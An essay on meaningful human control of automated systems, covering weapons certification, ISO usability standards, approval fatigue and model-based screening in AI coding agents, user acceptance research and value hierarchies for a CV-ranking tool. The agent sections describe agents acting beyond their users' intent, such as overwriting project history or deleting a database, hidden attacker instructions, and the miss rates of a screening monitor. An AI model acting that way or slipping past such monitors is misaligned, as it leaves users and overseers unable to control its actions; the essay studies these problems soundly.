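If operators are slow and often wrong, it may be better to test a system thoroughly and then let it work without them. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued for this in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She wanted to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

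Cummings used two military accidents to make her case. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots controlled their weapons, but they had little time. Someone on the radar aircraft supporting them had cleared the helicopters into the area, and the controller talking to the pilots didn't know. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. More control in the cockpit probably would not have helped, because the mistake happened during planning.

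Cummings concluded that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance what to attack and under what conditions. She proposed two levels of certification. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target was legitimate, and manufacturers and the military would have to prove that the weapon could identify and engage such targets better than people in similar circumstances. She thought that Tomahawk missiles already met this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not, so people had to keep that task for now. If such weapons ever became better than people, she argued, there would be an obligation to use them.

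Calvert replies that certification is part of meaningful human control. The certifier is a person who influences the system from a distance, so the system's behaviour can be traced back to them, as it can to a designer. The system must also keep responding to human reasons after certification. Cummings's objection would then apply only to a narrow idea of control, in which an operator supervises each action.

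Calvert seems right about the concept, and Cummings herself describes choosing targets in advance as a form of control. But tracing requires a certifier who can understand what the system will do. Cummings admitted that engineers didn't know how to test learning systems for errors in unforeseen conditions, and Calvert still lists this as a problem. Without such tests, investigators can identify who signed the certificate, but that person may have understood the system no better than the operator did.

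Testing whether a system is better than people also misses the possibility that the two together are better than either alone, as in the quiz experiment. A certifier would need to compare the system, the people and the combination before removing the operator. Even then, the certificate would cover only the conditions someone had thought to test. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages, so a certifier who tested them in those conditions would probably have approved them. When they failed in a larger outage, someone still had to be able to order the cars off the road.

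## Usability: whether people can work the controls

If the controls are usable, a supervisor who has to order a fleet of robotaxis off the road can find the right command, understand what it will do and give it in time.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) divides usability into three components in standard 9241-11. *Effectiveness* is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. *Efficiency* relates the results to the time, effort, money and materials used. *Satisfaction* is how well users' physical, mental and emotional responses match their needs and expectations. ISO treats usability as an outcome of use rather than a property of the product, so a stop command that works well for a rested supervisor with five cars may be useless to a tired one with 500.

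Usability also depends on which goal the developers measure. An automated car may score very well if the goal is getting to work, since most commuters rarely need to take over, but the same car and drivers may score badly if the goal is taking over within three seconds of an alert. A high usability score is therefore evidence of human control only if intervening was one of the goals measured.

### Control of the dialogue

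Control was part of usability long before AI products were common. ISO (1996) listed controllability among seven principles for "dialogues", meaning interactions between a user and a system. According to Userfocus' *ISO 9241 Part 110*, which summarises a later version of the standard, users should be able to control the pace and sequence of the interaction. ISO (2020) renamed the principles "interaction principles" and expanded controllability to include adapting the interaction to one's own needs.

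A usable system gives people control over their interaction with it, but not necessarily over its decisions. A recruiter may be able to pause a ranking program, undo her last step and rearrange the screen, but have no influence on the criteria it uses to rank applicants. The 2020 edition of the ISO standard, which ISO confirmed in 2025, doesn't cover the specifics of AI features or safety-critical systems.

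The 1996 ISO principles contained a conflict that has since become more serious. ISO wanted systems to explain an action and request confirmation if the consequences could be severe, but it also wanted designers to avoid unnecessary steps and automate whatever software could appropriately do. Every confirmation adds a step, so designers had to decide which actions had consequences severe enough to need one. For a word processor, they could list those actions, such as deleting a file, but nobody can list them all for software that writes and runs its own commands.

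### Where the standards place human control

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) extended their software quality standards to AI in standard 25059. In the first edition, ISO/IEC (2023) put human control in three places:

| Term | Meaning | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | How well a user can intervene appropriately and in time | Usability |
| Intervenability | How well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard | Security |
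| Human control of technology | Not defined | Societal and ethical risk mitigation |

Natale (2022) shows the placement under security in a table in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, and also places societal and ethical risk mitigation under "freedom from risk".

A robotaxi passenger relies on user controllability to change her destination, while a remote supervisor relies on intervenability to move the car before it blocks a fire engine. ISO/IEC considers it essential to intervenability that someone can observe the system's state and bring it from an unsafe state to a safe one. The passenger and the supervisor may both count as users under ISO's definition, which includes people who operate a system. The main difference between the two kinds of control is that intervenability exists to prevent harm. That is a good reason to keep them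 separate, because a team that treated all control as ease of use might give up the stop command for a simpler screen.

National standards bodies voted on a draft second edition between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of that draft, changes little about control. Both definitions stay the same. User controllability moves to "interaction capability", the new name for usability in the general software standard. A note still lists human control of technology without defining it. The main changes are alignment with other revised standards, a quality model for AI services, and environmental sustainability. The model for services includes "traceability", which concerns whether outcomes can be traced to or from users' needs. Unlike tracing, it doesn't require a person who can answer for those outcomes.

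The second edition does not appear to be out yet. ISO lists it at the close of voting, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* calls it a final draft that will replace the 2023 text, and CEN gives a publication date of July 2027.

Standard 25059 emphasises the interface, whereas technical specification 8200 is more about the functions behind it. There ISO/IEC (2024) sets two conditions for a controllable AI system:

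1. The system can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

The reactor at Three Mile Island failed the first condition because its operators could not see the water level. A robotaxi that has lost its connection fails the second condition for its remote supervisor. The specification also covers handovers from one controller to another and the *cost of control*, which includes time, energy and side effects. The congestion that Waymo's waiting cars caused in San Francisco would count as a side effect.

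### What timely intervention leaves out

The standards' phrase "in a timely manner" addresses timing, which tracking and tracing leave vague. Banner had a brake pedal, but the standards also require enough time to use it. A developer can specify that time in seconds and test it with drivers.

A user who intervenes in time may still do so for a bad reason. A program that filters out applicants over 50 may have excellent user controllability. The ISO/IEC definition of user controllability requires that users can intervene "appropriately", but doesn't specify whose reasons make an intervention appropriate.

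The standards also leave open who is responsible. In specification 8200, a controller can be an authorised human or "another external agent", and ISO/IEC explicitly does not presuppose who or what is in charge. A second program that monitored the first could therefore meet both conditions without any human monitoring either program. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is more modest and more accurate than saying it amounts to oversight.

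These definitions mostly leave out people who never use the interface. A rejected applicant cannot intervene in the ranking program, and a pedestrian has no control for stopping the car. ISO notes in its interaction principles that "user-system interaction" leaves out other people whom a system may affect. Its usability standard does recognise them as stakeholders, and counts harm to any stakeholder as harm from use. This gives developers a reason to protect applicants, who still have no influence over the program.

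In its usability standard, ISO prefers the term "use error" to "human error" or "user error" to avoid implying, as the headline after Three Mile Island did, that the user is to blame.

### Observable, predictable and directable machines

A good interface can give people much of the ability that control requires. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis and their co-authors developed an approach called *coactive design*, which treats robots as teammates that depend on people and on which people depend. They derive three requirements from this interdependence. For a robotaxi at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, these might mean:

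- **Observability:** the supervisor can see that the car has stopped because the lights are dark, and not merely that it has stopped.
- **Predictability:** she knows what the car will do next if she does nothing.
- **Directability:** she can tell it to proceed, wait or pull over, and it will.

Observability and directability resemble the two conditions in specification 8200. Predictability is an important addition, because a supervisor who can't anticipate what the car will do learns only after it has moved that she should have intervened. The stall warning on Flight 447 was observable, but its response to correct movements was the opposite of what a pilot would expect.

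Because the person and the machine depend on each other, the machine also needs to observe the person. The Tesla in the 2016 crash did not detect that its driver was not ready to step in. Under coactive design, this would be a fault in the joint system as well as a lapse by the driver.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, warns that greater transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. A supervisor who sees 40 sensor readings per car may be slower to notice the dark traffic lights than one who sees a single line of text.

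### Approval as a habit

An interface can also make things so easy that people stop exercising control. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, point out that usability work traditionally assumed machines that behaved as designed. People supervising AI have to notice when it doesn't behave as designed, even though smooth automation makes them less vigilant. The obvious remedy is to interrupt them and ask for approval, and the use of AI agents has now tested this on a large scale.

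An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on someone's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

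A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which is more revealing. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous, but they had evidently thought about it.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

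The decline is consistent with fatigue. But even testers who had seen few requests missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Developers protecting their own work might do better than the testers, who had no project to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval.

Independent work suggests that approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of them among those 80, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving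 it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

Even a perfectly clear command may not contain enough information for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information may lie outside the action. Suppose an agent asks to publish a folder of charts. This is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into the folder an hour earlier, which the user can't learn from the request.

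The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

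Approval requests can also create a moral crumple zone. If an agent deletes a company's database, the log will show that a user approved the command. This appears to link the deletion back to a responsible person, even though the user may have been answering the 60th request of the afternoon. The log won't show who decided that the agent should ask so often and display one line of code each time.

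### Alternatives to asking every time

Designers can reduce the number of approval requests in several ways. They can let users approve a whole plan instead of each step, or tell the agent to stop asking about a type of command, which gradually widens what it may do unsupervised. They can also let the agent work freely in a *sandbox*, an isolated area where it can do little damage. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Another approach is to screen actions by risk and stop only the dangerous ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reported in May 2026 that no commercial product had adopted this approach, though Anthropic's auto mode, released that March, looks like an example.

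In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model decides whether each potentially harmful action may go ahead. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

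In Anthropic's early tests, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Those 52 cases are a small sample, and they include actions that an employee had noticed and refused, so a careful person would have done better on some of them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for anyone who actually checks every command.

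Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they judged. Auto mode, which uses a model to screen commands, blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, raising the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have meant many interruptions for the person.

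Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, attackers' hidden instructions never succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but they succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so the test shows little about what the screening adds.

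Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. This is probably an improvement for tracking, because an agent responds better to its users' reasons when a screening model stops most of its dangerous commands than when users approve nearly everything. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

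Tracing is harder to satisfy, because the user may never see the command that causes the harm. Only the people who wrote the blocking rules or decided to rely on them could answer for that harm. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users can often avoid constant requests only by using an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over. Claude Code does let users and administrators add rules and specify which destinations to trust. An administrator who does this knowing the published miss rates is much better placed to answer for the result than someone who clicked "approve" out of habit.

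Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given how the testers performed, a single line of code is a poor basis for that review. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could undo an action. An approval request that described the planned change, its likely effects and whether it could be undone would be more like the plans that users do reject.

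## Acceptance: feeling in control and being in control

Users who switch off an agent's permission checks have accepted the agent but given up one of their ways to control it. Other people refuse systems that they could control well. Developers therefore can't infer acceptance from the controls they have built. They usually ask prospective users what they believe about the system and whether they intend to use it.

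### Predicting who will use a system

The most widely applied theory of this kind is the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis introduced in 1989. It holds that two beliefs determine whether someone intends to use a technology. *Perceived usefulness* is how far they believe it will make them more productive, and *perceived ease of use* is how far they believe using it will take no effort. Their intention then predicts whether they use it. *Determinants of Perceived Ease of Use* (Venkatesh, 2000) explains that ease of use makes people more willing to use a system both directly and by making the system seem more useful, because people can get more out of software that is easy to operate. Davis and his colleagues left attitude out of their final model, partly because people intended to use software they found useful even when they didn't like it.

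By 2003 the theory had seven prominent rivals. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared all eight models using data from four organisations over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intentions, meaning the differences between employees in how strongly they intended to use new software. Venkatesh and colleagues then combined the models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which explained 69% on the same data and 70% in two more organisations. It has four main constructs, which researchers measure by asking people how far they agree with statements like these:

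| Construct | What it measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Whether people expect the system to help them in their job | "Using the system increases my productivity." |
| Effort expectancy | How easy they think the system is to use | "I would find the system easy to use." |
| Social influence | Whether people who matter to them think they should use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system." |
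| Facilitating conditions | Whether they think they have the support and resources to use it | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." |

The first three constructs predict intention, while facilitating conditions mainly affect whether people actually use the system. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary change the strength of these effects. In the four organisations, effort expectancy mattered only shortly after training. Social influence mattered only where use was compulsory, and its effect faded as staff gained experience. An employee who says she intends to use a compulsory program may therefore mean only that she intends to comply.

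Control appears among the facilitating conditions, in the statement "I have control over using the system." Like controllability in ISO's interaction principles, this refers to control over one's use of a system, not over its decisions. It also measures only what people believe. Venkatesh notes that researchers have focused on perceived control because it interests them more than actual control when they want to understand behaviour. That makes sense for predicting use, since someone who wrongly thinks she can't work a program may never try it. But it means a recruiter can give the highest rating for control without having any influence over the rankings.

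### Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review that lists five main causes of this aversion, including a lack of perceived control, false expectations and a lack of incentives.

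Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use an algorithm. In their first experiment, 288 people were given nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students and forecast how the students had ranked on a maths test. They could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. They chose between using their own forecasts and using a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

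The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Yet even if people had always used the full two percentiles in the right direction, the model's average error would have fallen only from 17.5 to about 15.5 percentiles. The bonus went down in steps of five percentiles, so this improvement would not have earned anyone more money. People seem to have wanted some influence over the forecasts without caring much how large it was.

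The two-percentile limit would also prevent the forecast from tracking most of a person's reasons. Suppose a participant learned that a student had been seriously ill on the day of the test. The illness might be a reason to lower the forecast by 30 percentiles, but the participant could lower it by only two.

People who could adjust the model nevertheless made smaller errors than those who couldn't, because more of them used it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, obtained a less favourable result. In their online experiment, 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate participant. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and this preference was seven percentage points stronger among those who could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate,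 and letting them intervene made decisions worse.

The results probably differ because people had different alternatives to the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants otherwise mostly relied on their own, less accurate forecasts, so getting them to use the model improved accuracy by more than their adjustments could reduce it. In the later experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so switching to the algorithm didn't improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it.

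*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjustments may also make people feel that the final decision is their own. For tracing, this feeling is welcome if it is accurate. But someone who can change a forecast by at most two percentiles has very little say in it, and feeling that the forecast is hers might lead her to accept blame for mistakes in a model that other people built.

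### Controls that do nothing

Some controls have no effect. According to Smithsonian Magazine, New York City deactivated the buttons at its pedestrian crossings long ago, and an office thermostat may not change the temperature but only keep staff from calling the landlord.

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested such placebo controls on Twitter feeds in *The illusion of control* (2018). Participants saw a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity. It worked for some people and shuffled the posts at random for others. People were more satisfied with a slider than without one, whether or not it worked, and the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed wasn't what people expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the slider was random, much as the public blames an operator in a moral crumple zone.

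*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a partial replication by a team that included Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect on satisfaction. In the study, 762 Americans browsed a feed for a minute. Some had a working slider, some a random one and some no slider. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Fewer than a third of the people with a slider touched it. Using the random slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Results from 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds were similar.

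Hsu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. The original study showed people only 10 posts at a time, so even the random slider was useful because moving it brought up new posts. In the replication, people could see more posts by scrolling.

Other research also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 study implied. The idea that a meaningless choice makes people feel in control goes back to research on lotteries in the 1970s. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. Hsu and Karahalios (2024) let some viewers choose where advertisements appeared in a video. Many appreciated the choice because it let them prevent interruptions, and they would probably have been just as satisfied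 if the software had put the advertisements in the same places.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for a small but real adjustment than for a control that does nothing. Either can raise acceptance without giving people control over anything important. People may also mean different things when they say "I felt in control". Among people using their own Twitter feeds, those who had a slider but left it alone felt more in control but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this group may have meant they *could* change the feed, while people who used the slider may have meant they *had* changed it. Someone with a random slider could sincerely mean either. A developer who wants evidence of control has to check what the system does when people use the setting.

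Ineffective settings also exist outside the laboratory. Facebook's "Friends Only" setting supposedly restricted data to friends, but Facebook still shared the data with apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a five-billion-dollar settlement followed. Mozilla studied YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers and judged them ineffective, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Does this button work?*.

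Hsu and colleagues consider deceptive controls on social media rarely ethical, but they allow for exceptions, such as a platform ignoring requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the grounds that the person would endorse this. In terms of tracking, the platform would be responding to a good reason instead of the user's current wish. That could justify withholding the videos, but not obviously pretending that the button for requesting them works.

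### Trust that matches reliability

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable a system is. A company trying to increase acceptance will usually want people to trust its product more, but human control requires them to trust it less when it is less reliable, for instance when snow covers a car's sensors.

A feature can change people's trust in a system without changing the system. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to believe that it was better than they were. They were also more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm again. The model was the same for everyone, and since it did tend to outperform people, the feature probably brought their trust closer to what the model's performance justified. If the model had been worse than its users, the same feature might have misled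 them.

People can also trust a system to the right degree overall but in the wrong cases. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a recruiter follows its advice 90 times and rejects it 10 times. If she chooses those 10 cases at random, she will on average reject nine correct recommendations and one wrong one. If rejecting correct advice always causes a mistake and rejecting wrong advice always prevents one, she makes 82 correct decisions instead of the 90 she would get by always following the program. To do better than the program, she has to know which recommendations to doubt. Sele and Chugunova's participants tended to intervene least where the advice was worst.

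Some controls increase satisfaction while making good use of people's judgement. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that letting forecasters choose and configure their statistical model can make them more satisfied and reduce their later adjustments. Forecasters don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. Choosing and configuring models may therefore be a better use of a firm's experts than making small changes to every forecast.

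### Adoption, social acceptance and acceptability

So far "acceptance" has meant the willingness of individual users. A whole society's willingness to live with a system is a different matter, and neither settles whether the system is acceptable:

| | Question | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Do individuals use the system? | Accounts opened, and how often people use them |
| Social acceptance | Is the wider public willing to live with it? | Polls, complaints, protests and votes |
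| Acceptability | Ought people to accept it? | Moral arguments, together with facts about the system's effects |

Adoption and social acceptance can diverge widely, as they did in 2026 with personal agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That same month, AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64% of American adults held this view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

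These figures are compatible. Ten million is roughly one in 30 adults in the two countries, so most of the people worried about the pace of AI have probably never used Muse. Someone can also use an agent and want the industry to slow down, just as a commuter can drive to work and want less traffic. Both figures also have limits, since people who open an account may abandon it after a week, and the poll asked about AI in general, not about personal agents.

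Adoption figures also leave out the people an agent affects without their agreement. An agent that reads its user's messages to answer them also reads what the user's friends wrote, without giving those friends a chance to decline.

An agent isn't acceptable just because many people use it or approve of it in a poll. Riekki and Mämmelä hope that intelligent systems will measure people's condition and persuade them to act more sustainably. They also endorse a principle from the European Union's ethics guidelines, that people must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Users might happily accept a system that got them to use less electricity by exploiting their habits. Whether they should depends partly on whether the system gives them reasons they can consider and reject, which can't be judged from its popularity.

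### Human review and legitimacy

Organisations often have a person review automated decisions partly so that the people affected will see the decisions as legitimate. The experiment by Sele and Chugunova provides only indirect evidence that this works, because its participants were deciding whose advice to use, which made them more like recruiters than applicants. The seven-point increase suggests that people delegate more readily when they can step in themselves. An applicant who can't step in might still be reassured to know that someone else can, or she might care only about getting a fair result.

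If human review does reassure applicants, a firm could benefit from it even when the reviewer approves every decision the system makes. A rejection letter might truthfully state that a person had reviewed the application, even if that person had spent ten seconds on it and had never overturned a rejection. For the applicant, such a reviewer would be like the random slider, except that she couldn't try it out. Green warns about this false sense of security.

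In a summary of their study for an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova warn that keeping a human in the loop "is not a silver bullet". They expect the balance between uptake and accuracy to depend on the algorithm's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can see and process the information behind a recommendation. A firm could tell applicants about these factors and how often reviewers change a result. Disclosure might make the process seem less legitimate at first, but it would give applicants better grounds for trusting or distrusting it.

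### When refusal is a form of control

Members of the public who refuse a system may be exercising distal control over it, but only if their refusal changes what happens. A poll in which 64% of people say that AI is developing too fast has no such effect by itself. It becomes part of their control if legislators or companies slow down because of it and would not have done so had people thought otherwise. Suppose a city suspends its robotaxi permits because residents complain that the cars block fire engines, and restores them once the company has fixed the problem. The service then tracks the residents' reasons through the city government, which it would not do if the company merely waited for people to stop complaining.

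People also need a realistic way to refuse. A Muse user can close her account, but an applicant may have to give up the chance of a job to avoid a hiring program, and an employee may have no say in which software she uses. When people can't easily refuse a system, their use of it is weak evidence that they accept it. Even when leaving is easy, a company that sees 100,000 people close their accounts may not know whether they objected to the price, the mistakes or the agent's access to their messages. It might then add a slider that reassures users without addressing their objection. Public hearings and consultations can convey reasons as well as numbers, provided that someone with authority has to respond to them.

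A refusal can also be mistaken. Many of Dietvorst's participants turned down a model that would have earned them more money, and a city could ban cars that are safer than its human drivers. The residents would still have power over the cars but would be using it against their own interest in safety. On Veluwenkamp's view of tracking, this counts against simply obeying the majority, though the residents' right to decide what happens on their streets still counts when they misjudge a risk.

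Refusal also helps with tracing. Millions of people can't jointly answer for what a robotaxi does, but their objections can make it harder for officials to claim ignorance. A mayor who licenses the cars after residents have warned her about blocked fire engines knows about the risk and knows that people will hold her to account. If an agency needed public approval before adopting an algorithm, as Green proposes, people would have a definite chance to object while officials could still act on their objections.

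This kind of control depends on people noticing that something is wrong. A setting that does nothing, or a reviewer who never overturns a decision, may keep them satisfied enough not to complain. They then lack control over the system in front of them and are less likely to demand that a regulator or the company change it.

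## Writing control into a specification with the other three requirements

Usefulness, usability, acceptance and control belong in the same specification, the list of requirements developers build and test against, because they compete for the same screen space and working hours. For control, the specification states what a human reviewer is supposed to catch. If nobody writes this down, a reviewer who never overturns a decision can go unnoticed for years.

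In this invented example, a software company is developing a tool that ranks CVs. One of its customers gets about 400 applications per vacancy, and its recruiters spend three minutes on each, or 20 hours in all. The tool scores every CV against the criteria in the job advertisement and lists the highest scores first. Recruiters then choose whom to interview.

### From a value to a requirement

"Recruiters shall have meaningful human control over the tool" is no easier to check than the same sentence about a weapon. The value hierarchy, which van de Poel (2024) describes in *Design for values*, turns such a sentence into norms and then into requirements. For the CV tool, part of it might look like this:

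1. Value: someone can fairly answer for every applicant the firm turns away.
2. Norm: a recruiter who knows the tool's limits judges each application before the firm rejects it.
3. Requirements: the tool has no command for rejecting applicants in bulk, no recruiter handles more than 100 applications a day, and in trials recruiters notice at least 80% of the good applications that the tool has ranked far too low.

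A norm must be an appropriate response to its value, and the norms under a value must together be enough to respect it. The norm above isn't enough. A hiring manager who asks for ten years' experience also helps decide whom the firm rejects, so the hierarchy needs another norm about people who set criteria.

A team also has to decide what a value means before deriving anything from it. Van de Poel shows this with privacy, which can mean secrecy, control over one's data, or data flows that suit their context. For the CV tool, secrecy would mean collecting as little as possible. Control over one's data would mean letting applicants decide what the tool may read. Under the third meaning, the company couldn't use a CV sent to one employer to train a tool for another, even if it kept the CV secret.

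Designers can also work upwards by asking what a requirement is for. If the draft specification requires the tool to show scores to two decimal places, and nobody can say why, the team should delete that requirement. The decimal places may even do harm by making the scores look more precise than they are.

The values can come from laws, codes of conduct and the people affected. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) start from human rights and derive requirements with stakeholders. Job applicants count as stakeholders too. But a team can't simply adopt whatever people say they value, since some employers may value hiring people like themselves.

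The hierarchy makes it easier to see where people disagree, though it doesn't prove that 80% is the right threshold. A trade union might accept the value and the norm but still think that one good applicant in five is too many to miss.

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set out a similar process in its standard 7000 (2021). A team describes how and where people will use the system. It then asks stakeholders what benefits and harms they expect, how the system might affect people's character, and which duties are at stake. The team ranks the resulting values, writes "ethical value requirements" for them and derives system requirements from these, partly by assessing risks. It records the results in a value register.

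A company can follow this process and still build a poor tool, because IEEE leaves the thresholds to the team. One company might require recruiters to notice 80% of bad rankings and another only 30%. The register would at least help an inspector find out who chose the 30% threshold and why.

### Where the tool can work and where it ought to

A team that starts from "control" could easily overlook something. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a checklist in *Meaningful human control*. They consider four properties necessary:

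1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the machine stays within it.
2. People and machines have appropriate and compatible representations of the system and its context.
3. The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility makes property 3 more precise, and the forward and backward links make property 4 more precise. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the list through discussion across several disciplines, not experiments. They don't claim that the four properties guarantee control, and they don't specify how much of each is enough.

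An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, weather and traffic. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea to a *moral operational design domain*, which also considers where a system ought to work. For example, someone can use a hammer as a weapon, but that doesn't make the use acceptable.

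The CV tool can reliably rank applications for office jobs only in the languages its developers tested. It could also rank the firm's current employees by their old CVs to help choose whom to dismiss, but it shouldn't, because those CVs contain nothing about how people have worked since. The specification should exclude both CVs in untested languages and decisions about dismissal. Better language software might make the first restriction unnecessary, but not the second.

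A team can study earlier cases and hold interviews and workshops to find the moral boundaries. People's reasons may conflict. For example, an employer may want a standard application form because it makes comparisons fairer, while applicants may want to present themselves in their own way.

The machine also has to stay within the boundaries. Some aircraft have *envelope protection*, which stops pilots' commands from taking the aircraft beyond its limits. Similarly, the CV tool could send an application in an untested language to a recruiter instead of scoring it. It should put such applications in a separate, clearly visible list, because recruiters might treat them as the worst applicants if they appeared at the bottom of the ranking.

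Moral limits are harder to enforce. Suppose the specification forbids the tool from marking applicants down for time spent raising children. Removing the word "parental" from CVs won't help if the tool can infer a parental break from the dates. Developers could require that adding such a break to otherwise identical CVs hardly changes their average rank, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees may not hold in real use. They also expect moral boundaries to stay unclear, since people disagree about morals. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide unclear cases, even if that means barring the firm from using the tool.

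### What the score means to the recruiter and the tool

A recruiter might take a score of 90 to mean that an applicant would probably do the job well, but the tool might have calculated how closely the CV resembles those of people the firm hired before. Even if the recruiter and the tool both did exactly what the firm expects, the tool would rank good applicants with unusual careers far down the list, and no one would notice.

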